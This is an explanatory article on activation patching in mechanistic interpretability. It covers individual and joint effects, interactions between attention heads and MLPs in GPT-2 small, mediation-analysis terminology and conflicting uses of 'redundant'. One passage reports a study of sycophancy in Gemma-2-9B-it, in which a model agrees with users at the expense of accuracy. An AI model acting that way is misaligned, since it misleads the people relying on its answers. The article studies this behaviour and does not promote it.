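# Joint and individual causal effects of changing interacting components in neural networks, and how to choose between them

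## Changing a network's parts to learn what they do

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. In its basic experiment, called an intervention, a researcher runs a trained network on some input, changes an internal value partway through, lets the computation finish, and compares the result with the output without the change. If the output differs, the altered part had some causal influence on it, at least for that input.

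A researcher can change one part or several in the same run. Changing one part alone measures what it contributes while everything else works as usual. Changing ten parts together measures their combined contribution, which generally differs from the sum of ten separate measurements. This matters because nearly every study scores parts one at a time and then uses those scores to pick or remove whole sets, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

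### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token position by a vector, a long list of numbers. It then updates these vectors layer by layer. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can change separately. Each layer has two kinds, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads copy information from earlier positions into the current one, and a head "attends" to a position in proportion to the weight it gives that position. An MLP is a small feed-forward network that processes each position on its own.

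Every component computes something from the stream and adds the result back. If x is the stream entering a layer, then

- after the attention heads: z = x + head₁(x) + head₂(x) + …
- after the MLP: x′ = z + MLP(z)

where each component first rescales its input to a standard size. After the last layer the network turns the stream at the final position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token a more probable next word.

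The untransformed x and z on the right-hand sides let information bypass every component. What an early head writes into the stream reaches later layers whether or not the components in between use it, and the outputs of other heads in the same layer bypass a given head too. A researcher can therefore remove almost any component and still get an output to measure. The measurements are hard to interpret, however, because later components apply nonlinear functions to the sum of the changed component's output and everything that bypassed it, so the effect of a change depends on what else is in the stream.

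### A patching experiment, step by step

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Researchers call the task of predicting it indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs this task.

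The main output measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one (here, Mary minus John). It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The measure ignores every other word in the vocabulary. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49%.

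The sentence above is the clean prompt, the one that shows the behaviour. The experiment also needs a corrupted prompt, which matches it but lacks whatever triggers the behaviour. For IOI a good choice is the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing singles out one person as the recipient. The experiment then runs as follows:

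1. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component at every position.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between Mary and John.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, discard its output and insert the stored one.
4. Let all later components compute from the altered stream as they normally would.
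5. Record the logit difference between Mary and John again, and subtract it from the first.

This is called patching. Researchers repeat it over many prompt pairs and average the results. The two prompts in each pair have to line up token for token, or a value taken from one word's position would be inserted at another's.

In step 3, the researcher can overwrite several components' outputs in the same run, for example twenty, and each then takes its stored value whatever happens upstream. If a later head's output normally depends on an earlier head's, patching both heads prevents the later one from responding to the change in the earlier one. Patching only the earlier head lets the later head's output change in response.

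Ablation is the same operation, but its purpose is to remove a component's information. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or a value from some other input. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three names, built on the same template. This preserves whatever a head does on all such sentences, such as signalling that a name comes next, and removes what depends on the particular names. Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, inserting clean values into a corrupted run, and the result is usually different.

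### Individual, joint and total effects

Some notation makes the different effects precise. Let S be a set of components, and let Y(S) be the logit difference when the network runs on the clean prompt with every component in S at its corrupted value. Y(∅), with nothing patched, is the ordinary clean run. Then:

- the individual effect of component i is Y(∅) − Y({i});
- the joint effect of the set S is Y(∅) − Y(S);
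- the total effect is Y(∅) minus the logit difference, between the same two names, when the network runs on the corrupted prompt itself.

A positive effect means that the components were helping the right answer.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured these quantities on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs. The head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) has an individual effect of 0.29. Patching all 26 heads that Wang and colleagues assigned to the task at the same time gives a joint effect of 4.75, whereas their individual effects add up to 5.66. Patching all 144 heads in the model lowers the logit difference by 3.68.

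That last figure is also the total effect, because only heads can carry information from the names to the final word "to", which is the same in both prompts. With every head at its corrupted value, the final position must hold exactly what it holds in a run on the corrupted prompt. So patching 26 heads does more damage than replacing the entire prompt, which would be impossible if each component contributed a fixed share of the total. Interaction is the part of a joint effect that the individual effects leave out.

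*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention as fixing the values of a set of variables. The set can have one member, so an individual effect is a special case of a joint effect rather than the more basic quantity. Individual effects are popular because they take less compute to measure. Scoring 26 heads one by one takes 26 patched runs per prompt pair, while scoring every subset of them would take about 67 million.

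### Estimand and estimator

A figure like 0.29 is an estimate of an estimand, the exact quantity an experiment aims to measure. The procedure that produces the estimate is called the estimator. For a patching experiment, the estimand has to specify which components change, what values replace theirs, how to score the output, and which population of prompts to average over. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes patching similarly, as a claim about a set of components with a metric averaged over a stated population of interventions. If an evaluation samples its candidate components, the sampling method helps define that population.

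Running exact patches on 1,000 sampled pairs is one estimator. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates the same effect without a separate run for each component, so a researcher can compare the accuracy of the two. Individual and joint effects are different estimands, as are the effects of patching from a matched prompt and from an average. It makes no sense to ask which estimand is more accurate, and two teams measuring different ones can report different numbers for the same head and both be right.

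More data does not fix a badly chosen estimand. The 95% confidence interval on L9H9's average individual effect is ±0.037. With 1,000 pairs, that width implies a standard deviation between pairs of about 0.6, twice the average effect. We therefore know the average precisely but still know little about what the head does on any one sentence.

### Where the practice comes from

The vocabulary of effects comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics concerned with the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself act on the disease. The total effect is the difference in outcomes with and without the drug. To isolate the effect that runs through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug while giving each patient as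 much aspirin as they would have taken with it. This is rarely possible in a clinic, because it requires knowing how the same patient behaves both with and without the drug.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, carried the idea over to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the place of the aspirin. Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. That change is the total effect. For the indirect effect of a neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set only the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". (They reported proportional changes instead of differences, so their effect sizes do not compare directly with logit differences.)

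Pearl's practical obstacle does not arise in neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt under any intervention. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) say that a mediator can be a neuron, an attention head, a full layer or a group of these.

### The heads behind indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 small, looking at each stage for heads that influenced the ones they had already found. This gave them a circuit, a set of components that they claim carries out the behaviour. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Together they list the names, remove the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

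The table gives the role Wang and colleagues assigned to each group on the Mary and John sentence, and the individual effects Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured.

| Group | Role | Heads and individual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attend to the first and record where it was | L0H1 +0.18, L0H10 +0.17, L3H0 +0.54 |
| Previous-token | Copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it | L2H2 +0.06, L4H11 +0.45 |
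| Induction | At the second "John", find that following word and so supply the same signal of repetition by another route | L5H5 +1.08, L5H8 +0.11, L5H9 +0.38, L6H9 +0.44 |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", pick up the signal and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) | L7H3 +0.51, L7H9 +0.99, L8H6 +1.21, L8H10 +0.96 |
| Name mover | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | L9H6 −0.47, L9H9 +0.29, L10H0 +0.38 |
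| Negative name mover | Attend to names like the name movers, but push their logits down | L10H7 −1.25, L11H10 −0.83 |
| Backup name mover | Take over copying when the name movers are missing | L9H0 −0.02, L9H7 +0.34, L10H1 +0.11, L10H2 +0.05, L10H6 +0.18, L10H10 +0.11, L11H2 −0.36, L11H9 +0.05 |

Some of the evidence for these roles comes from changing a whole group of heads at once. Wang and colleagues patched all four S-inhibition heads with values from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles. The logit difference between the right and wrong names went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the wrong name's logit was now higher by almost as much as the right name's had been.

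The heads' individual effects only partly match their roles. Name movers write the answer into the output, yet patching the name mover L9H6 alone raises the logit difference, and another name mover, L9H9, scores well below the induction head L5H5, which acts several steps earlier. When all 144 heads are ranked by individual effect, heads from the earlier steps take the first nine places. Among the name movers, L10H0 ranks tenth, L9H9 twelfth and L9H6 third from last. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and this joint ablation led them to the backup heads.

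GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between Mary and John remains the usual test case because Wang and colleagues mapped it by hand and removed whole groups of heads, a test few published circuits have had. The model is tiny by current standards and the task is of little interest in itself, but researchers can use the circuit to check a new method against labels that the method did not produce. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call it the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing literature to compare with. The circuit is now so familiar that OpenAI's GPT-5 described its parts in an answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), although the answer credited the work to the wrong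 laboratory.

The map covers attention heads but leaves out the MLPs, even though ablating every MLP after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Other models also may not divide up so neatly. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

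## Measuring two components alone and together

The smallest experiment that can reveal an interaction involves two components, A and B. The researcher runs the network four times on the clean prompt:

1. with neither component changed, which gives Y(∅);
2. with only A at its corrupted value, which gives Y({A});
3. with only B at its corrupted value, which gives Y({B});
4. with both at their corrupted values in the same run, which gives Y({A, B}).

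Subtracting each of the last three results from the first gives A's individual effect, B's individual effect and their joint effect. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the individual effects:

I(A, B) = [Y(∅) − Y({A, B})] − [Y(∅) − Y({A})] − [Y(∅) − Y({B})]

which simplifies to Y({A}) + Y({B}) − Y(∅) − Y({A, B}).

The interaction also equals B's conditional effect minus its individual effect. B's conditional effect, Y({A}) − Y({A, B}), is the drop in Y from changing B when A has already been changed. An interaction of −0.5 therefore means that B's effect is 0.5 smaller once A has been changed, and also that A's effect is 0.5 smaller once B has been changed. Because the formula treats A and B alike, it cannot show which of them depends on the other.

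The results of the first three runs do not constrain the result of the fourth. Anyone who adds up individual effects to predict a joint effect therefore assumes that the interaction is zero, as MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out in a post on attributing a model's behaviour to interactions.

With many prompts, it is best to compute the interaction on each prompt and then average. The four runs on a prompt have correlated errors. A confidence interval based on the spread of the per-prompt interactions accounts for this correlation, but one made by combining four separate intervals does not. The per-prompt interactions also show whether an average near zero comes from prompts with no interaction or from positive and negative interactions that cancel out.

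### Pairs that are both needed, interchangeable or additive

Suppose each component either carries its clean information or does not, and the output measure is 1 when the behaviour is fully present and 0 when it is absent. The table shows the results of the four runs for three simple ways the output might use A and B.

| The output … | Neither changed | A changed | B changed | Both changed | Individual effects | Joint effect | Interaction |
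|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs both (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | −1 |
| needs either one (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | +1 |
| gets half from each (additive) | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ and ½ | 1 | 0 |

The joint effect is 1 in every row, so we cannot distinguish these cases from the joint run alone. The individual effects alone would be misleading in two of them. In the AND case they add up to 2, which is more than the network could lose, and in the OR case neither component appears to matter.

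A chain of two heads behaves like AND when the second head uses the first head's output, because removing either one breaks the chain. For OR, MacLeod and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises French. Replacing any one word of a long French sentence with an English word leaves the classifier's output as "French", but replacing all the words changes it.

The same reasoning applies to real components, which take continuous values. MacLeod and colleagues use the example of a function that multiplies its two inputs, x·y. If patching replaces x with x′ and y with y′, the four runs give an interaction of −(x − x′)(y − y′), which is negative when both values fall. AND is this same product with values of 0 and 1. OR is x + y − xy, and the minus sign in front of the product makes the interaction positive. Adding terms such as 3x or 5y changes the individual effects but not the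 interaction. Transformers compute many products. For example, an attention head multiplies the weight it gives a position by the content it copies from there, so a component that affects where the head attends will interact with one that affects the content at that position.

The interaction can also be larger in magnitude than the whole behaviour. Suppose the output is 1 when A and B are both clean or both corrupted, and 0 otherwise. Corrupting either one alone lowers the output by 1, but corrupting both leaves it unchanged, so the interaction is 0 − (1 + 1) = −2.

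### The interaction depends on the output measure

Effects that add on one scale usually don't add on another. In an imaginary network that chooses between Mary and John, A and B each add 2 to a logit difference that would otherwise be −1. The logit difference is then 3 with neither changed, 1 with either one changed and −1 with both changed. The next table shows these runs scored in three ways.

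| Output measure | Neither changed | One changed | Both changed | Joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of Mary, out of the two names | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.68 | +0.24 |
| Whether Mary beats John | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

Two components whose effects add look like perfect substitutes when scored by accuracy. It is therefore better to measure interactions on logits first, since components write into the residual stream by addition and logits are the output measure closest to it. Accuracy is still a valid measure, and may be the right one for someone who cares only whether the model answers correctly, but it mixes the effects of the two components with the position of the threshold for a correct answer.

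### Two MLPs in the Greater-Than task

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran the four-run experiment on the early MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the Greater-Than task. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a two-digit ending above 32. The corrupted version starts the war in 1701. The output measure is the average logit of all endings above the starting year minus the average logit of all other endings. To ablate an MLP, they replaced its output at each position with its average output at that position over the year-01 prompts. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompt pairs.

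Removing MLP1 (counting layers from zero) lowers the measure by 0.374, and removing MLP2 lowers it by 0.517. If the two simply added, removing both would cost 0.891. It costs 1.107, so the interaction is

1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = +0.216.

The sum of the individual effects is therefore about a fifth smaller than the effect of removing both MLPs together. Removing MLP1 has an effect of 0.374 when MLP2 is intact and 0.590 when MLP2 has already been removed. This is a mild version of the OR pattern, in which each component partly compensates for the other's removal.

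Not all the other pairs show this pattern. The table gives results for all six pairs, along with a second measurement that patches in values from each prompt's own year-01 partner instead of an average.

| Pair | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, patching |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
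| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who first mapped this circuit in 2023, described the early MLPs as a chain in which each relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. A chain should give negative interactions. Removing an early MLP takes away part of what a later one works on, which leaves the later one with less to lose. (Part of the early MLP's effect also travels through the later one, so the two individual effects count it twice. Shared paths are a cause of non-additivity in their own right.)

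The pairs with MLP0 fit the chain well, but the pairs of MLP2 with MLP1 or MLP3 do not. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2's function overlaps with those of its two neighbours. The original study of the circuit did not ablate MLPs in combination, so there is no earlier result to check this against. But the signs agree between the two kinds of replacement, and every confidence interval excludes zero.

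However, each figure is a net amount, because dependence lowers the interaction, overlap raises it, and the same two components can have both relations. The small value for MLP1 and MLP3 might mean that they have little dependence or overlap, or that the two nearly cancel. We also can't tell from +0.216 whether MLP2 makes up for MLP1 by doing the same work all along or by doing more of it when MLP1 is missing.

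The value also varies a good deal between prompts. The 95% confidence interval on the average of +0.216 is ±0.013, which with 1,000 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 0.21, about as large as the average.

### From pairs to larger sets

Three components have three pairwise interactions, and there may still be something left over, a part of the joint effect that neither the individual effects nor the pairs account for. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general formula for this. For any set S of components,

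Y(∅) − Y(S) = (the sum of the individual effects in S) + (the sum of I(T) over every subset T of S with at least two members)

where

I(T) = −Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · Y(R), summed over every subset R of T.

Here |T| is the number of components in T. The second formula takes the result of every possible patch within T, including no patch at all, and adds them up with alternating signs, a method that mathematicians call inclusion-exclusion. For a pair it gives back the four-run formula. For a triple it gives

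I(A, B, C) = Y(∅) − [Y({A}) + Y({B}) + Y({C})] + [Y({A, B}) + Y({A, C}) + Y({B, C})] − Y({A, B, C}).

The proof counts how often each measurement appears in the decomposition. The formula for I gives the individual effect when applied to a single component, so the right-hand side is the sum of I(T) over every non-empty subset T of S. Each measurement Y(R) appears once for every T that contains R. If S has k members outside R, there are "k choose j" ways to enlarge R by j members, and the signs alternate with j, so the coefficients of Y(R) add up to (1 − 1)^k = 0. The exceptions are Y(S) and Y(∅). Y(S) appears exactly once, with a minus sign, because no larger subset contains S. Y(∅) is left with a plus sign because the sum omits the empty set, whose term would have cancelled it. The sum is therefore Y(∅) − Y(S), the joint effect.

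This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any network and any output measure. The interactions always make up the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects, but the identity gives no reason to expect them to be small or to disappear in larger subsets.

A set of n components has 2ⁿ subsets. Leaving out the empty set and the n single components, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 interaction terms:

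| Components in the set | Interaction terms | Of which pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,013 | 45 |
| 26 (the IOI heads) | 67,108,837 | 325 |

Measuring every pair among the 26 IOI heads is feasible. It takes 352 runs per prompt pair: one with nothing changed, 26 with one head changed, and 325 with two. Stopping at pairs means assuming, without testing, that larger subsets add nothing new.

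Three mutual backups show how this can fail. Suppose that any one of A, B and C is enough to produce the behaviour.

| Components changed | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – |
| Any one | 1 | 0 |
| Any two | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 1 |

When three components back each other up, every individual effect is zero, and so is every pairwise interaction (1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0). The triple interaction is 1 − 3 + 3 − 0 = +1, which is the entire behaviour. A researcher who measured only single components and pairs would conclude that none of the three does anything. With four mutual backups, every triple interaction would also be zero.

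The sign of a triple interaction doesn't show whether all three components are necessary or any one is enough. If the behaviour needs all three, each individual effect is 1, each pairwise interaction is −1 and the triple interaction is +1, so the joint effect is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. If any one component is enough, the triple interaction is also +1, but the individual effects and pairwise interactions are all 0.

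MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating the whole set at once and comparing the effect with the sum of the single-ablation effects. This check takes fewer runs, only n + 2 for n components. If the two values differ, some components in the set interact, although the check does not show which ones. If they agree, either nothing interacts or the interactions cancel out.

Large positive and negative interactions can partly cancel, leaving only a modest gap between the joint effect and the sum of the individual effects. For the 26 IOI heads, this gap is −0.91, which is the total of all 67 million interaction terms. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured 44 of the pairwise interactions directly, pairing each of the four S-inhibition heads with the nine heads that act before them and with the two negative name movers. The 36 interactions with earlier heads are all negative and add up to −3.49, while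 the eight with negative name movers are all positive and add up to +2.62.

### Pairs in other networks and tasks

The two strongest interactions among those 44 pairs both involve the S-inhibition head L8H6. In one, patching L8H6 cuts the induction head L5H5's effect from 1.08 to 0.58, an interaction of −0.503. This dependence is expected from Wang and colleagues' map of the circuit, where L8H6 uses the signal that L5H5 helps to supply.

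The interaction between L8H6 and the negative name mover L10H7 is +0.630, but neither head is a backup for the other. The interaction is positive because L10H7 does less harm when L8H6 is removed, with its individual effect shrinking from −1.25 to −0.62. A positive interaction can be read as mutual backup only when both components help, so the individual effects need to be reported alongside it.

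In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) patched pairs of components together in GPT-2 small, using two datasets for studying gender bias. For each pair, they subtracted the sum of the two single-intervention results from the joint result. The differences range from about −0.0004 to +0.005 for pairs of attention heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 on one dataset, and from about −37 to +11 for pairs of whole MLP layers on the other. Because both the datasets and the components differ, these ranges don't show whether MLPs interact more than heads.

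These differences also can't be read directly as interactions, because Yan and colleagues count a rise in the metric as positive, whereas a noising effect counts a fall as positive. Their subtraction also matches the interaction only if the metric is a change from the unaltered run. Otherwise, it subtracts the unaltered run's value one time too many. They argue that, for these models and metrics, the results contradict earlier reports that effects are close to linear, and they use this to motivate a method for searching whole sets. Others had made this kind of comparison earlier, including Zhang and Nanda, who studied joint patching of adjacent layers in 2023.

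Outside language, *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small transformer with 16 attention heads that decides whether a jet, a spray of particles from a high-energy collision, came from a top quark. Rai and Ganguly selected six heads as a circuit, set their outputs to zero one at a time and in all 15 pairs, and measured how much the average logit difference between the two classes fell.

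Eleven of these pairs contain heads from different layers, and their interactions range from −0.441 to +0.020. The most negative is between the two most important heads, L0H1 and L1H3. Changing them harms performance by about 1.51 and 1.50 separately, and by 2.57 together. Several other interactions are close enough to zero that the heads' separate effects essentially add.

The four pairs within a single layer, which Rai and Ganguly emphasise, have far more negative values, down to −1.512. I would not rely on these values without a rerun.

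Solving the published sums for the individual effects gives about 1.51 for masking L0H1 alone and 0.73 for masking L0H2 alone, yet masking both has an effect of 0.732. In all four same-layer pairs, this one and three in the next layer, the joint effect equals the smaller individual effect to within rounding. If these results are correct, L0H1 is one of the two most important heads in the network but contributes nothing once L0H2 is masked. A programming error in which the second mask overwrites the first would produce the same numbers, as would any other fault that left only the less important head masked.

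In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) examined sycophancy in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They compared several kinds of sycophantic prompt and found 26 heads, out of 96 tested, whose ablation especially disrupted agreement driven by warmth. They describe two of these heads, L22H9 and L22H3, as synergistic because ablating both disrupts the model much more than ablating either one alone.

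That comparison is too weak to support the conclusion. Two purely additive heads would also pass it, since their joint effect is always larger than either individual effect. Even a pair with a negative interaction can pass, as L0H1 and L1H3 do in the jet classifier. Synergy, in the sense of a positive interaction, requires the joint effect to exceed the sum of the individual effects.

### Two opposite meanings of "redundant"

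Researchers call components redundant when they seem to do the same job, but they attach the word to opposite experimental results.

| Source | What counts as redundancy | Sign of the interaction, for helpful components |
|---|---|---|
| MacLeod and colleagues | Removing any one does nothing, removing all of them does a lot | Positive |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | A component's effect grows once another with the same function is gone | Positive |
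| Rai and Ganguly | Removing both costs less than the sum of the separate costs | Negative |
| Jain and colleagues | Removing a second head adds little to the damage from the first | Negative, or zero if neither removal does any damage |

When the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects, removing the first component has already destroyed some of what the second contributed, as happens when the two act in sequence. Rai and Ganguly, and Jain and colleagues, both found joint effects below the sum and explain them by compensation, meaning that when one head is missing the other makes up for it. But compensation would make the joint effect exceed the sum, because removing A alone would have little effect if B compensated for it, and the full effect would appear only when both were removed.

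Someone who wants to shrink a network might read that two heads are redundant and delete one. This is safe if "redundant" means that each head backs up the other. If it means only that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects, deleting one head may do most of the damage that deleting both would.

Similar outputs don't determine how two heads interact either. Rai and Ganguly support their reading with the cosine similarity between the average outputs of L0H1 and L0H2, which is 0.92 (1 means the same direction). Yet two heads can write identical vectors into the residual stream and have no interaction if later layers respond linearly to the total. If later layers respond only above some threshold, the sign of the interaction depends on where the threshold lies. The interaction is positive when one copy is enough to reach the threshold, which makes the heads backups,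 and negative when both copies are needed.

If a paper reports all four measurements and states whether it measures effects as decreases or increases in the output, readers can work out the sign of the interaction. "The joint effect exceeds the sum" and "the joint effect falls short of the sum" are longer than "redundant", but they make the direction clear.

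## Choosing the direction of the change and the replacement value

Even the effect of a single component depends on the state of the rest of the network. Most of the individual effects above come from noising, which inserts corrupted values into a clean run. Denoising inserts a clean value into a corrupted run, and its effect is the resulting rise in the logit difference. Vaidvanathan and colleagues did both for every attention head in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the name mover L9H9, the noising effect is 0.294 and the denoising effect is 2.575. Both experiments switch the head between the same two values, so the difference between the effects must come from the rest of the network.

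### Four outputs for one component

Comparing the two directions requires four outputs. In the table, the first subscript indicates the prompt and the second indicates the component's value, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted.

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Y₁₁, the ordinary clean run | Y₁₀, the noising run |
| Corrupted prompt | Y₀₁, the denoising run | Y₀₀, the ordinary corrupted run |

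- The noising effect is Y₁₁ − Y₁₀.
- The denoising effect is Y₀₁ − Y₀₀.
- The first minus the second is INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀.

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus INT. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe INT as the interaction between a component and its bypass, which is everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component.

The total effect, Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, is the noising effect plus Y₁₀ − Y₀₀. Statisticians call this remainder the pure direct effect. It is the effect of switching the prompt from corrupted to clean while the component stays corrupted. Splitting the noising effect into its two parts gives

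total effect = denoising effect + pure direct effect + INT.

For L9H9 the total effect is 3.68, so the pure direct effect is 3.68 − 0.294 = 3.386. The three terms add up to the total effect: 2.575 + 3.386 − 2.281 = 3.68. Restoring this one head recovers 70% of the total effect, and restoring everything except this head recovers 92%. INT is negative because the two recoveries overlap.

INT has the opposite sign to I, the interaction defined for noising. If the bypass is treated as a second component B, corrupting both A and B gives the ordinary corrupted run, so the four-run formula becomes I = Y₁₀ + Y₀₁ − Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, which is −INT. An OR pair, with I = +1, therefore has INT = −1, and an AND pair has INT = +1. I is positive when a component matters more with the other one corrupted, and INT is positive when it matters more with the rest of the network clean. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use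 both conventions in one paper, INT for a component against its bypass and "cross-interaction" for pairs, so the −2.281 for L9H9 and the +0.216 for MLP1 and MLP2 in the Greater-Than task both indicate overlap.

### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Researchers who use patching often say that they estimate the natural indirect effect, but statisticians use that name for two quantities. Pearl uses it for the effect of keeping the treatment at its baseline and changing only the mediator, to the value it would take under treatment. If the corrupted prompt is the baseline, this is the denoising effect. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, calls this quantity the pure indirect effect and shows that what researchers often report as the indirect effect also contains a "mediated interaction", which is INT. He uses "natural indirect effect" for the sum of the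 two, which is the noising effect.

| Patching experiment | Pearl's name | VanderWeele's name |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising effect, Y₀₁ − Y₀₀ | Natural indirect effect | Pure indirect effect |
| Noising effect, Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ | Natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with the sign flipped | Natural indirect effect |

Robins and Greenland defined a "pure direct effect" and a "total indirect effect" in 1992, which add up to the total effect. Pearl adopted their pure direct effect in 2001 but renamed it "natural", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the resulting confusion by using the terms "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect".

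Pearl also proved that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In patching terms, the total effect is (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) − (Y₀₁ − Y₁₁). The equation has no separate interaction term because its second part holds the component at its clean value and so already includes INT.

*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which two definitions of the natural indirect effect give very different values. A drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero, and INT is the whole effect. The proteins' natural indirect effect is therefore zero in Pearl's sense and equal to the total effect in VanderWeele's. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity in a patching study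 by stating which prompt they ran and which value they inserted.

### INT as curvature

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that INT measures how curved the rest of the network is. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, let δ_B be the same difference for its bypass, and let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output measure. The four runs then evaluate Ψ at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. If Ψ is smooth, as it is in standard transformers,

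INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. The noising effect is the change in Ψ from moving along δ_M with the bypass clean, and the denoising effect is the change from the same move with the bypass corrupted. They differ only if the slope along δ_M changes as the bypass moves along δ_B, and a second derivative measures exactly that.

Three toy networks from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) make the sign easier to see. Each network applies one nonlinear function to x, the sum of its two heads' outputs. In the version below, each head adds 1 to x when it is present.

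| Function | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x − 1, 0), which acts as AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which acts as OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| max(x, 0), which adds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The AND function bends upwards, because nothing happens until x passes a threshold. The OR function bends downwards, because one head already brings it to its maximum. (These functions have sharp corners, so the formula with H̄ does not strictly apply to them, but the four-output definition does.)

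The formula also limits how large INT can be:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (the largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram).

INT is zero if either the component or the bypass has the same value on both prompts, or if the effects of changing the two add. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved the patched values of six IOI heads gradually from clean to corrupted, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The bound guarantees a small INT when the prompts produce similar activations, but INT can also be small when the activations are very different, if Ψ is nearly flat.

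Halving both δ_M and δ_B roughly halves the noising and denoising effects but cuts INT to about a quarter. The noising and denoising effects should therefore agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are close. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all attention heads by each effect and computing the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical order.

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
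|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than, starting year changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
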